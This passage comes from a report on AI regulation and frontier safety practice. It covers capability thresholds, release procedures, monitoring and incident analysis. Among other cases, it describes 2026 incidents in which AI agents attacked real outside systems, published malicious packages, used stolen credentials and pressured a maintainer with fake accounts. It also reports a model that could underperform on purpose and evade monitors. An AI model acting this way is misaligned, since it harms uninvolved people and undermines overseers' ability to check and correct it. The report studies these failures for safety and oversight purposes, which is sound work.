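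SB 53 does not cover the harm, because nobody dies and the damage does not come from one incident. The law still applies to the developer, which must assess whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. California addresses discrimination in separate employment rules, which have covered automated decision systems since October 2025.

| Harm | AI Act | SB 53 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
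| Older applicants lose out | Yes, under the high-risk rules from December 2027 | No | Yes, if the organisation looks |
| The assistant invents a gap in someone's CV | Yes, as a question of accuracy and oversight | No | Yes, if the organisation looks |
| All 400 employers reject the same people | Weakly, because the high-risk rules treat each system separately | No | In part; NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI includes "homogenization" |
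| Someone uses the model to plan a biological attack | Yes, under the systemic-risk rules | Yes | Yes, if the organisation looks |

A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and truthfully tell its customers that it had assessed its model for catastrophic risk. An employer that took this as evidence that the model was safe to use in recruitment would be relying on an assessment that did not consider harm to job applicants.

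### When "sociotechnical" still means a model test

A document can describe AI as sociotechnical in its introduction and then require only benchmark scores. For example, a hypothetical company policy might read, "We take a sociotechnical approach to risk. Before release, we evaluate every model for harmful bias on recognised benchmarks." Only the second sentence requires any work, and a team building a hiring model could do that work without meeting a recruiter or an applicant.

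NIST's framework recommends much more than this, but organisations decide how much of it to apply. An organisation could run a few tests from the "measure" function, skip most of "map", and still describe itself as aligned with the framework. Customers would have to ask for its "map" documentation to find out what it had skipped.

To check whether a standard or law requires more than model tests, a reader can skip the introduction and list each duty with the evidence that would satisfy it. If the developer could produce all of that evidence on its own computers, the document requires only model tests.

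Another check is to imagine a change around the model and ask whether the text requires anyone to notice or act. Suppose an employer halves its recruitment staff, and those who remain start accepting every ranking without reading the applications. The model is the same, but applicants are at greater risk. The AI Act's high-risk rules require the employer to keep competent people in charge of oversight, so it would probably be in breach. The developer's obligations under SB 53 would not change. The Code counts the level of human oversight as a source of systemic risk, but a developer with 400 customers would not learn about one employer's staff cuts unless it had arranged to find out.

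### Triggers based on the model

Laws need some way to decide who has duties, and using a property of the model, such as the computing used to train it, has clear advantages. A developer knows in advance how much computing a training run will use. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after a million seconds, or about 12 days, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 116 days. Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will, and can argue against the classification. A regulator can therefore learn about a model before anyone outside the company uses it, which would be impossible if the law relied on measuring effects on society.

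The objection that a trigger based on computing use misses the relevant risk is right about recruitment, where bias against older applicants depends on the hiring records, the instructions and the recruiters, and hardly at all on computing use. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that capability thresholds suit risks to fundamental rights poorly, because a test of the model's performance may not reveal them. They also warn that companies may game any classification, for example by describing a product so that it falls into a category with lighter rules.

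Triggers based on computing also become outdated as methods improve. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, half the European threshold. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding benchmarks.

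The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. Read literally, the definition could stop covering a model that is still as useful to a criminal as before. Regulators need an absolute measure for that kind of danger.

Model-based triggers are still worth keeping for dangers that come from the model itself, if lawmakers use them to decide who must investigate, not what they must investigate. A developer above the threshold can be required to examine its own staffing and decision-making, as the Code already provides for. Harms such as unfair hiring need a trigger based on use, and the EU is right to have both kinds.

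### Auditing duties that concern the whole system

An oversight duty can be audited if it is worded specifically. Developers sometimes object that nobody can audit a duty such as "ensure adequate oversight", whereas an outsider with access can rerun a model test in a day. A more specific rule could require a recruiter to read a random 5% of rejected applications each week and log each decision, with the power to reinstate candidates. If the recruiter had skipped 5% of these reviews, an auditor who checked a random sample of 60 required reviews would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was skipped.

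The auditor cannot tell from a log whether the recruiter thought about the application, but could check by planting strong applications with low rankings, much as the hospital planted invented conversations in its clinicians' queue. This takes more effort than running a benchmark and requires the employer's cooperation.

Bank supervision shows that regulators can examine organisations as well as software. In November 2026 the American regulator of national banks, the OCC (2026), gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", meaning AI in ordinary business such as credit decisions and fraud detection. The framework covers the purpose of each system, human control, governance, suppliers, documentation and independent challenge inside the bank. Examiners already visit banks and can demand records, which most AI regulators cannot do.

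European standards bodies have also had to spell out such duties. According to European Parliament Research, they missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk AI and had published only one standard by October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system, a duty that concerns the organisation.

Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 is another route, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the certifying bodies. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has procedures and follows them, within a scope the organisation proposes. A buyer should ask whether that scope includes the product on sale. At Shell's Moerdijk plant, inspectors mostly confirmed that the right documents existed, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could easily do the same.

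Since 2023, New York City has required a narrower audit in recruitment. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a bias audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The rule applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or breaking the law. A better rule would require employers to record that decision and their reasons, and let the regulator inspect the record.

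Harm spread across many organisations is the hardest to audit. The 400 employers average 90 extra rejections each, so many of them could pass a statistical check that the group as a whole would fail. The developer may be able to detect the pattern across its customers, but its contracts with them may forbid it from looking. A regulator could collect anonymised results from all 400, but it would need the legal power to do so and a common format for recording age and outcome.

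## Combining capability thresholds with system-level analysis before release

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds in that framework. The developer also decides whether its safeguards are good enough for a release.

### How a safety framework works

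OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August and September 2026 is a well-documented example. A developer starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. For cyberattack, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how malicious people might use the model to break into critical systems, or how the model might take harmful actions that nobody authorised.

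The developer then sets a capability threshold. OpenAI, for example, has two levels for cyberattack, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out an attack on a well-protected target from a broad instruction.

Evaluations show whether the model has reached the threshold. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attack code, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the host computer.

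OpenAI acted before it had all this evidence. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out is sensible, because proof may arrive late. Anthropic (2026) had a similar difficulty in February, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

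OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests, it refused 91.5% of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for the previous model. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses software that blocks dangerous requests, closer checks on risky accounts, and monitors that can stop the model.

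Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

### The companies' thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compared the wording of three companies' thresholds in July 2026. The table below updates its Anthropic entry using version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that month. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 wording for Astra, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a new version is coming.

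| Company | Cyberattack | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Lower: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Upper: it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same test, for people with low to medium resources |
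| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: it automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: as described above | High: it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats. Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without human help |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on expected harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

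In April 2026, Anthropic said that many models already gave the kind of help described in its upper threshold for weapons, if the threshold was read literally. It rewrote the threshold in May. The new version probably describes the danger better, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a threshold if the company may rewrite it once models appear to reach it.

Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned cyberattacks but postponed setting a threshold for them, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* illustrates the effect with two models from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but this did not trigger any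 provision of Anthropic's policy.

The two models may be closer in ability than those results suggest, because ten attempts is a small number and both models completed 22 steps on average. The paper proposes a common minimum threshold, which a model would cross if it could complete the whole attack even once within a fixed computing budget. The threshold must specify the budget because models do better with more computing power.

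### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI's scorers adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

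| Area | Median company | Best score any company achieved, criterion by criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows how much companies could improve by copying each other. The potential gain is largest in governance, which a company can change without scientific advances. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Many documents also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had broken a promise.

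The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, which may be more or less than what they do. The scorers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. One of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write the risk-management proposal they used as their benchmark. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% may be out of date.

### Joining the two methods

A capability threshold helps a developer decide when to act, but the fact that a model has crossed one indicates little about whether the system around it is safe. Astra would have reached the Critical level whether five or 500 people at OpenAI could approve a new tester. Hazard analysis can find weaknesses in that system, but it has no natural stopping point.

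Capability thresholds and system-level analysis can correct each other. The threshold starts the analysis and limits it to the ways one kind of harm could happen. The analysis identifies the safeguards needed. It can stop once each route to the harm has a safeguard, an owner and a measurement, and the remaining risk is below a level the developer chose beforehand.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

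These figures are rough, because the inputs are the authors' own assumptions and the estimate ignores the help that defenders get from AI. Nearly three quarters of the damage comes from phishing and other common attacks, where the authors think AI helps defenders most. The increase is also only 14% of their $500 billion baseline, which could itself be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so it would be hard to confirm from damage statistics. The calculation is still a useful warning, because it implies that even safeguards that stopped nine out of ten attackers would leave almost seven times the target.

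A combined procedure could have six steps:

1. The developer starts the procedure as soon as it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.
2. Analysts map who controls access to the model and what it can reach, and look for hazards.
3. The developer names a safeguard for each hazard and an owner with the power to enforce it.
4. It sets operating limits, which state who may use the model, for what, and on which systems.
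5. It chooses indicators to watch after release.
6. It decides in advance which results will narrow or end access, and who will act on them.

### An invented release in two stages

Suppose a developer's new model completes a simulated attack on a company network in four of ten attempts, and its predecessor never did. This crosses the developer's cyber threshold. The developer wants to offer the model first to 50 organisations that defend important software, and later to everyone, with its strongest cyber abilities blocked.

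The analysts start from two losses: criminals shut down a hospital or a power company, or the model itself damages a system it had no permission to touch. They map the 50 organisations, the developer's monitoring team, and the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. From this, they identify three hazards.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Owner | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal is using a defender's account | Physical security keys; a registered list of systems that each defender may test | Head of customer security | Time from alert to action | Suspend the account if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes |
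| The model can reach systems outside the list | Network rules that block every other address | Head of infrastructure | Number and age of exceptions to the rules | Close every exception after 30 days unless the owner renews it |
| Known flaws are waiting for a fix | A weekly limit on new reports | Head of vulnerability reporting | Reports received compared with flaws fixed | Pause the search when 600 flaws are open |

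No test of the model would reveal the third hazard. If each organisation reports ten serious flaws a week, the maintainers receive 500 reports, and they may be able to fix only 300. Without a limit, 1,800 known flaws would still be open after nine weeks, and a thief who stole the list could exploit the flaws without any AI. If the developer then cut new reports to 150 a week, the maintainers would need another 12 weeks to clear the list. The developer would do better to limit reports from the start or pay for more maintainers.

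The developer is giving defenders a head start so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. General release should therefore depend on both the date and how many flaws remain unfixed.

General release also greatly increases the workload of the people who review alerts. In the first stage, the 50 organisations run 20,000 sessions a day and the monitoring software flags 1% of them. At ten minutes each, the 200 flags take about 33 hours to review. The developer has 20 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flags, or 120 hours in total. After general release there are 5 million sessions a day. Even if the software flags only 0.1% of them, the 5,000 flags would take 833 hours to review, and the reviewers would get through about 14% of them.

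The model and the monitoring software have not changed, but the safeguard now fails most of the time. The developer could hire about 120 more reviewers, release to fewer people, or let the software stop flagged sessions automatically. Automatic stops will interrupt some legitimate work, which OpenAI accepted when it released Astra.

The withdrawal rule should make it easier to narrow access than to widen it, unlike the published rules that Carlucci and colleagues studied. In the invented company, the safety manager on call can act alone to suspend an account or the whole service, but restoring it takes two people and a written reason. Withdrawal can also hurt people, for example by leaving a hospital without the model it uses to detect intruders, so the developer should keep an older model ready and rehearse switching to it. These measures don't work for a model that people have already downloaded.

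### Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models

Anthropic followed a similar sequence in 2026. In April, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

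Defenders therefore had about nine weeks with the model class before the public did. The sequence resembles the invented case, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it set no condition for starting or ending the restricted stage. Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, but it could be less cautious next time without breaking a commitment. Outsiders also had no published target, such as a number of flaws fixed, for judging the move to general release.

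Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If competitors kept to the trend, they would have a similar ability to exploit flaws by about November, whatever Anthropic did. A developer in this position can choose how to use its lead but cannot extend it indefinitely. Whether nine weeks was long enough depends on how many flaws the selected organisations had fixed by June.

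Developers can also send some requests to a weaker model instead of withdrawing a system entirely. If monitoring reveals problems with one kind of request, they can redirect only those requests and keep the rest of the service running.

### What to measure after release

The indicators in the invented case come from Carlucci and colleagues, who proposed them for AI agents that write code at an AI developer. They want auditors to see the time from alert to intervention, the volume of AI-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to security rules. They also suggest checking the quality of a sample of reviews, because reviewers can keep up with a growing queue by reading less carefully.

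OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good rule because it calls for a pause when there is doubt. But an agent could keep working for up to an hour, so the fastest and most dangerous actions need automatic blocks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

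A time limit helps only if the clock starts early enough. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe tests at OpenAI in which agents communicated with each other and reached the internet without permission. Staff noticed some of this in late May but did not understand its significance, and a wider investigation began only on 19 July. Measuring from the July alert would make the response look much faster than measuring from the first sign. After each incident, investigators should therefore find the earliest sign and measure from there.

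Indicators can also look good because a model has learned to avoid the monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. OpenAI has found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall, so these results are evidence of ability rather than intent. They are still a reason to test the monitors regularly with staged violations instead of treating a month without alerts as proof of safety.

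### What the public and auditors should see

Some of these figures would help attackers. A list of exceptions shows where safeguards don't apply, and a table of response times might show when nobody is monitoring the system, such as on Sunday nights. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend two levels of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures, and an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted outside body, would get the full data in confidence.

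Averages in the public figures can hide the dangerous cases. A developer could truthfully report that it usually acts on an alert within ten minutes even if one alert in 20 waits six hours. It should also publish the share of alerts that exceeded its response-time limit, which reveals the delays without telling attackers when to attack. The auditor can then check the individual alerts.

An auditor also has to be independent. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and it asks them to publish comments within 30 days of receiving its Risk Report, which the company issues every three to six months. But the policy requires a full outside review only in limited cases. One is when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Another is when the trust that helps oversee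 the company requests one. A dangerous cyber capability alone would not trigger a review.

### What outside reviewers found

Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming, which the team in the RobotCorp trial tried to reuse, gives an idea of what outside checking can find. Its argument is that an AI model covertly pursuing its own goals would need both the stealth of the best humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

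For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months. They praised the case as unusually clear, but found several basic omissions:

- It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition.
- It did not specify whether "the model" included tools, memory and filters.
- It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
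- It did not describe what new behaviour would make the argument invalid, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument says are missing.

The reviewers also challenged the claim about stealth, citing accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary checks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 an error in newly installed software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

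The CrowdStrike example is strong because the damage came from access to a trusted update channel, even though nobody hid anything. An AI agent with the same access might need to conceal only one change. The Knight Capital loss is weaker evidence because it falls below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm.

Most of these problems concern the system around the model, so they support adding a hazard analysis to a threshold decision. The reviewers found them by reading published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether its oversight of its agents works, or whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

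### Pressure to release

A developer could use this procedure to justify releasing more. Once it can point to vetted customers, monitors and a withdrawal rule, it may treat a threshold as negotiable. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 framework generally does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it is not much of a commitment. Without a stated level, a developer can count almost any safeguard as sufficient.

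One safeguard is a rule that system-level findings can add release conditions but cannot remove those the capability threshold requires. The rule would need an exception for defenders, who need a model that refuses less. For them, the developer would replace some refusals with vetting, and an outside reviewer should approve the substitution and its expiry date.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists evidence that an auditor would need to judge whether a developer's safeguards work, including how often false identities pass the customer checks, how often attackers bypass the monitoring, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. No official body can currently demand this evidence to enforce a common threshold. Until one can, readers should treat a developer's description of its safeguards as an unverified claim and give more weight to figures that an independent reviewer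 has seen.

Competition is the hardest objection to answer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Its current policy recommends strict measures for the whole industry but does not bind Anthropic to follow them alone. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly advanced model.

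This argument has some merit, but if every developer measures its risk against the others, they can lower their standards together without anyone breaking a promise. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring its board and trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can slow down. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but it did so after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

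The analysis need not take long. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, or about three weeks for six people working full time. That would have fitted into the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, if the reviewers had been given access from the start. Developers can also do much of the work before a model crosses any threshold, because the people who approve customers, answer alerts and grant exceptions change less often than the model does. When a model crosses the threshold, analysts can update an existing map and spend most of their time on what the new model changes.

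## Investigating an incident that has several causes

An incident may reveal something that even careful analysts missed when they mapped the system before release. How much they learn from it depends on how they look for causes. An investigator searching for a root cause works backwards from the harm, asks what led to each event, and stops at one that seems to explain the rest. Nancy Leveson objects, in Dobbe's summary, that such chains of events draw attention to technical faults and operators' mistakes and away from the conditions that made them likely.

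Nancy Leveson's CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the ideas behind STPA to accidents that have already happened. Investigators name the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it. They then reconstruct the control structure as it worked at the time, which may differ from the one in the company's documents. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its decision seemed reasonable. They also look for problems between controllers, such as two teams that each expected the other to run a check. Finally, they recommend changes at every level that could have enforced the constraint, from the software to the regulator.

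Asking why an action made sense to the person who took it gives investigators something to change. It doesn't excuse the action, because blame and breach of duty are separate questions.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

The findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the 2016 Tesla crash fit this method well, although the board has its own procedures. The direct explanation is that the car neither braked nor sounded a warning, and the driver did nothing. In its first public statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay engaged.

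The NTSB also asked why the driver had stopped supervising the car. It found that he relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits. The car monitored his engagement by how he handled the steering wheel, which the board did not consider effective. In Leveson's terms, the car was meant to make sure that the driver was watching the road, but it got feedback only about his hands. After many miles without trouble, a driver also had little reason to expect trouble from the next truck.

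The American road-safety regulator had closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its conclusion and the NTSB's can both be right, because Autopilot worked as designed and the danger came from how drivers used it. The NTSB asked carmakers to limit automated driving to the conditions they had designed it for and to find better ways of detecting driver inattention. It also asked the regulator to check that carmakers had applied these limits.

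### Real failures and technical vocabulary

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), Raji and Dobbe compared three problems from an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with real failures that seemed to match them. The 2016 paper classified accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong.

| Technical problem | Real case | What the term leaves out |
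|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration: a system should do no harm while it learns | Tesla and Uber improved their cars with data from public roads, and people died | How the companies supervised drivers |
| Negative side effects: a system causes harm that nobody anticipated | Netflix used subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, and was sued over privacy | The company gained from the data while subscribers bore the risk |
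| Scalable oversight: checking the real goal often enough is too expensive | A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in an IBM Watson tool that gave treatment advice | Privacy law kept patients' records from the developers, so the tool relied on guidelines and journals |

In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the test driver was looking at a phone, which resembles a problem that technical researchers call "absent supervision". But Uber's managers could already review drivers' behaviour after each trip and rarely did, and the NTSB criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". A better supervision feature would have achieved little if managers had ignored that too.

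Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction. They chose a few cases to fit three terms, so their comparison shows that the technical vocabulary is incomplete, but not how often it misleads. A series of incidents in 2026 also complicates their conclusion, because investigators found problems with both the model and its surroundings.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

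Developers and governments test a model's hacking ability by asking it to find data hidden on a simulated network. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google went beyond such tests and acted against real outside systems.

Four of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude models, in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloading users' data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified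 its target as real, but it continued in most replays from the same transcript.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

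Source-based categories each capture something true about these incidents.

| Category | What it captures | The remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Irregular's tests had an internet connection that nobody intended | Check the network before each test |
| Misalignment | Mythos 5 pursued its task recklessly and explained away evidence that its targets were real | Change the training |
| Misuse | Testers had switched off the filters that stop criminals from using a model to hack, in order to measure what it could do | Keep other safeguards in place when the filters are off |
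| Structural pressure | Testing with open internet access and no filters was common practice | Agree on standards for testers |

Either an isolated network or a more cautious model would have prevented the attacks, so an investigator looking for a root cause could defend blaming either the network or the model. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that diagnosis and identified two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, although it still thought that isolated networks would have prevented the incidents.

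Investigators using CAST avoid this choice by examining what each party failed to enforce. The table combines Anthropic's and AISI's published findings with some inferences about what each party expected of the others. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding led to Irregular's misconfiguration.

| Party | Constraint it did not enforce | Why this seemed reasonable | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
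| Irregular | Test machines cannot reach the internet | A misunderstanding about the set-up | Anthropic set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without filters |
| Anthropic, as Irregular's customer | The prompt names the systems a model may attack, and somebody notices contact with others | The tests were supposed to be isolated | More thorough monitoring |
| Anthropic, as developer | Tests before release detect recklessness | Nobody had tried a test with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution | Anthropic added such tests |
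| AISI, network | Agents can reach only what the task requires, and staff can stop them during a run | AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models | Tighter internet limits and live monitoring |
| AISI, task | Every task has a permitted solution, and the prompt rules out attacks on outsiders | Trained models had not seemed to need such a rule | Checks that tasks are solvable as intended |
| Mythos 5 | It leaves real outsiders alone | It stated that its targets were simulated | Newer models show less biased reasoning |
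| The security company | A scanner that opens suspicious software holds no live credentials | Unknown | Unknown |

CAST treats software as a controller with its own picture of the situation, so investigators can ask what Mythos 5's picture was. They can also rerun the model with one fact changed, which the NTSB can't do with a driver's last minutes.

### Replaying the attack with new information

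Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did this for AISI. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested that it thought they were characters in the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model.

When an agent's work grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces the earlier steps with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator generated the responses, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer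 and what the test allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

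The team also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see whether the original incident was a fluke.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. OpenAI's models attacked more with each release, but Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

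Later models may make this harder. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's scoring, awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Why neither the test nor the model is a full explanation

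Two findings count against a purely contextual explanation, in which the tests misled the model because it was in an exercise and so mistook everyone it met for part of it. Correcting this mistake in the replays changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did. In the 100 scenarios, models in the same situations attacked in between 0% and 60% of runs, depending on the model.

Mythos 5 behaved very differently after small changes to its surroundings, which is evidence against the view that the model is simply reckless and the circumstances only gave it an opportunity. The instruction not to attack reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%. Anthropic found a similar effect when it replayed its own incident with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder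 came three turns earlier.

The low rates of newer models can't be treated as fixed properties of those models either. Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulations and delivered malicious code 0.3% of the time in AISI's. The teams used different scenarios and counted different actions, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a buyer who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

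One Anthropic result seems to conflict with AISI's. When Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. AISI's 16 additions had no such effect. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, when the model was about to commit to its plan, while AISI put its additions in a long summary, when the model was about to submit its code. Nobody has tested the two versions side by side.

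The replays start in the middle of an attack, so they show how hard it is to stop Mythos 5 but not whether the same information would have kept it from starting the attack. All of the evidence comes from hacking exercises, and much of it relies on the models' own written reasoning.

Even so, operators should state what an agent may not do, repeat the rule close to the point where the agent acts, and add a barrier that works even if the agent ignores the rule. That barrier should not rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Carlucci and colleagues had warned of a similar weakness in human reviewers who check an agent's code against the agent's own explanation.

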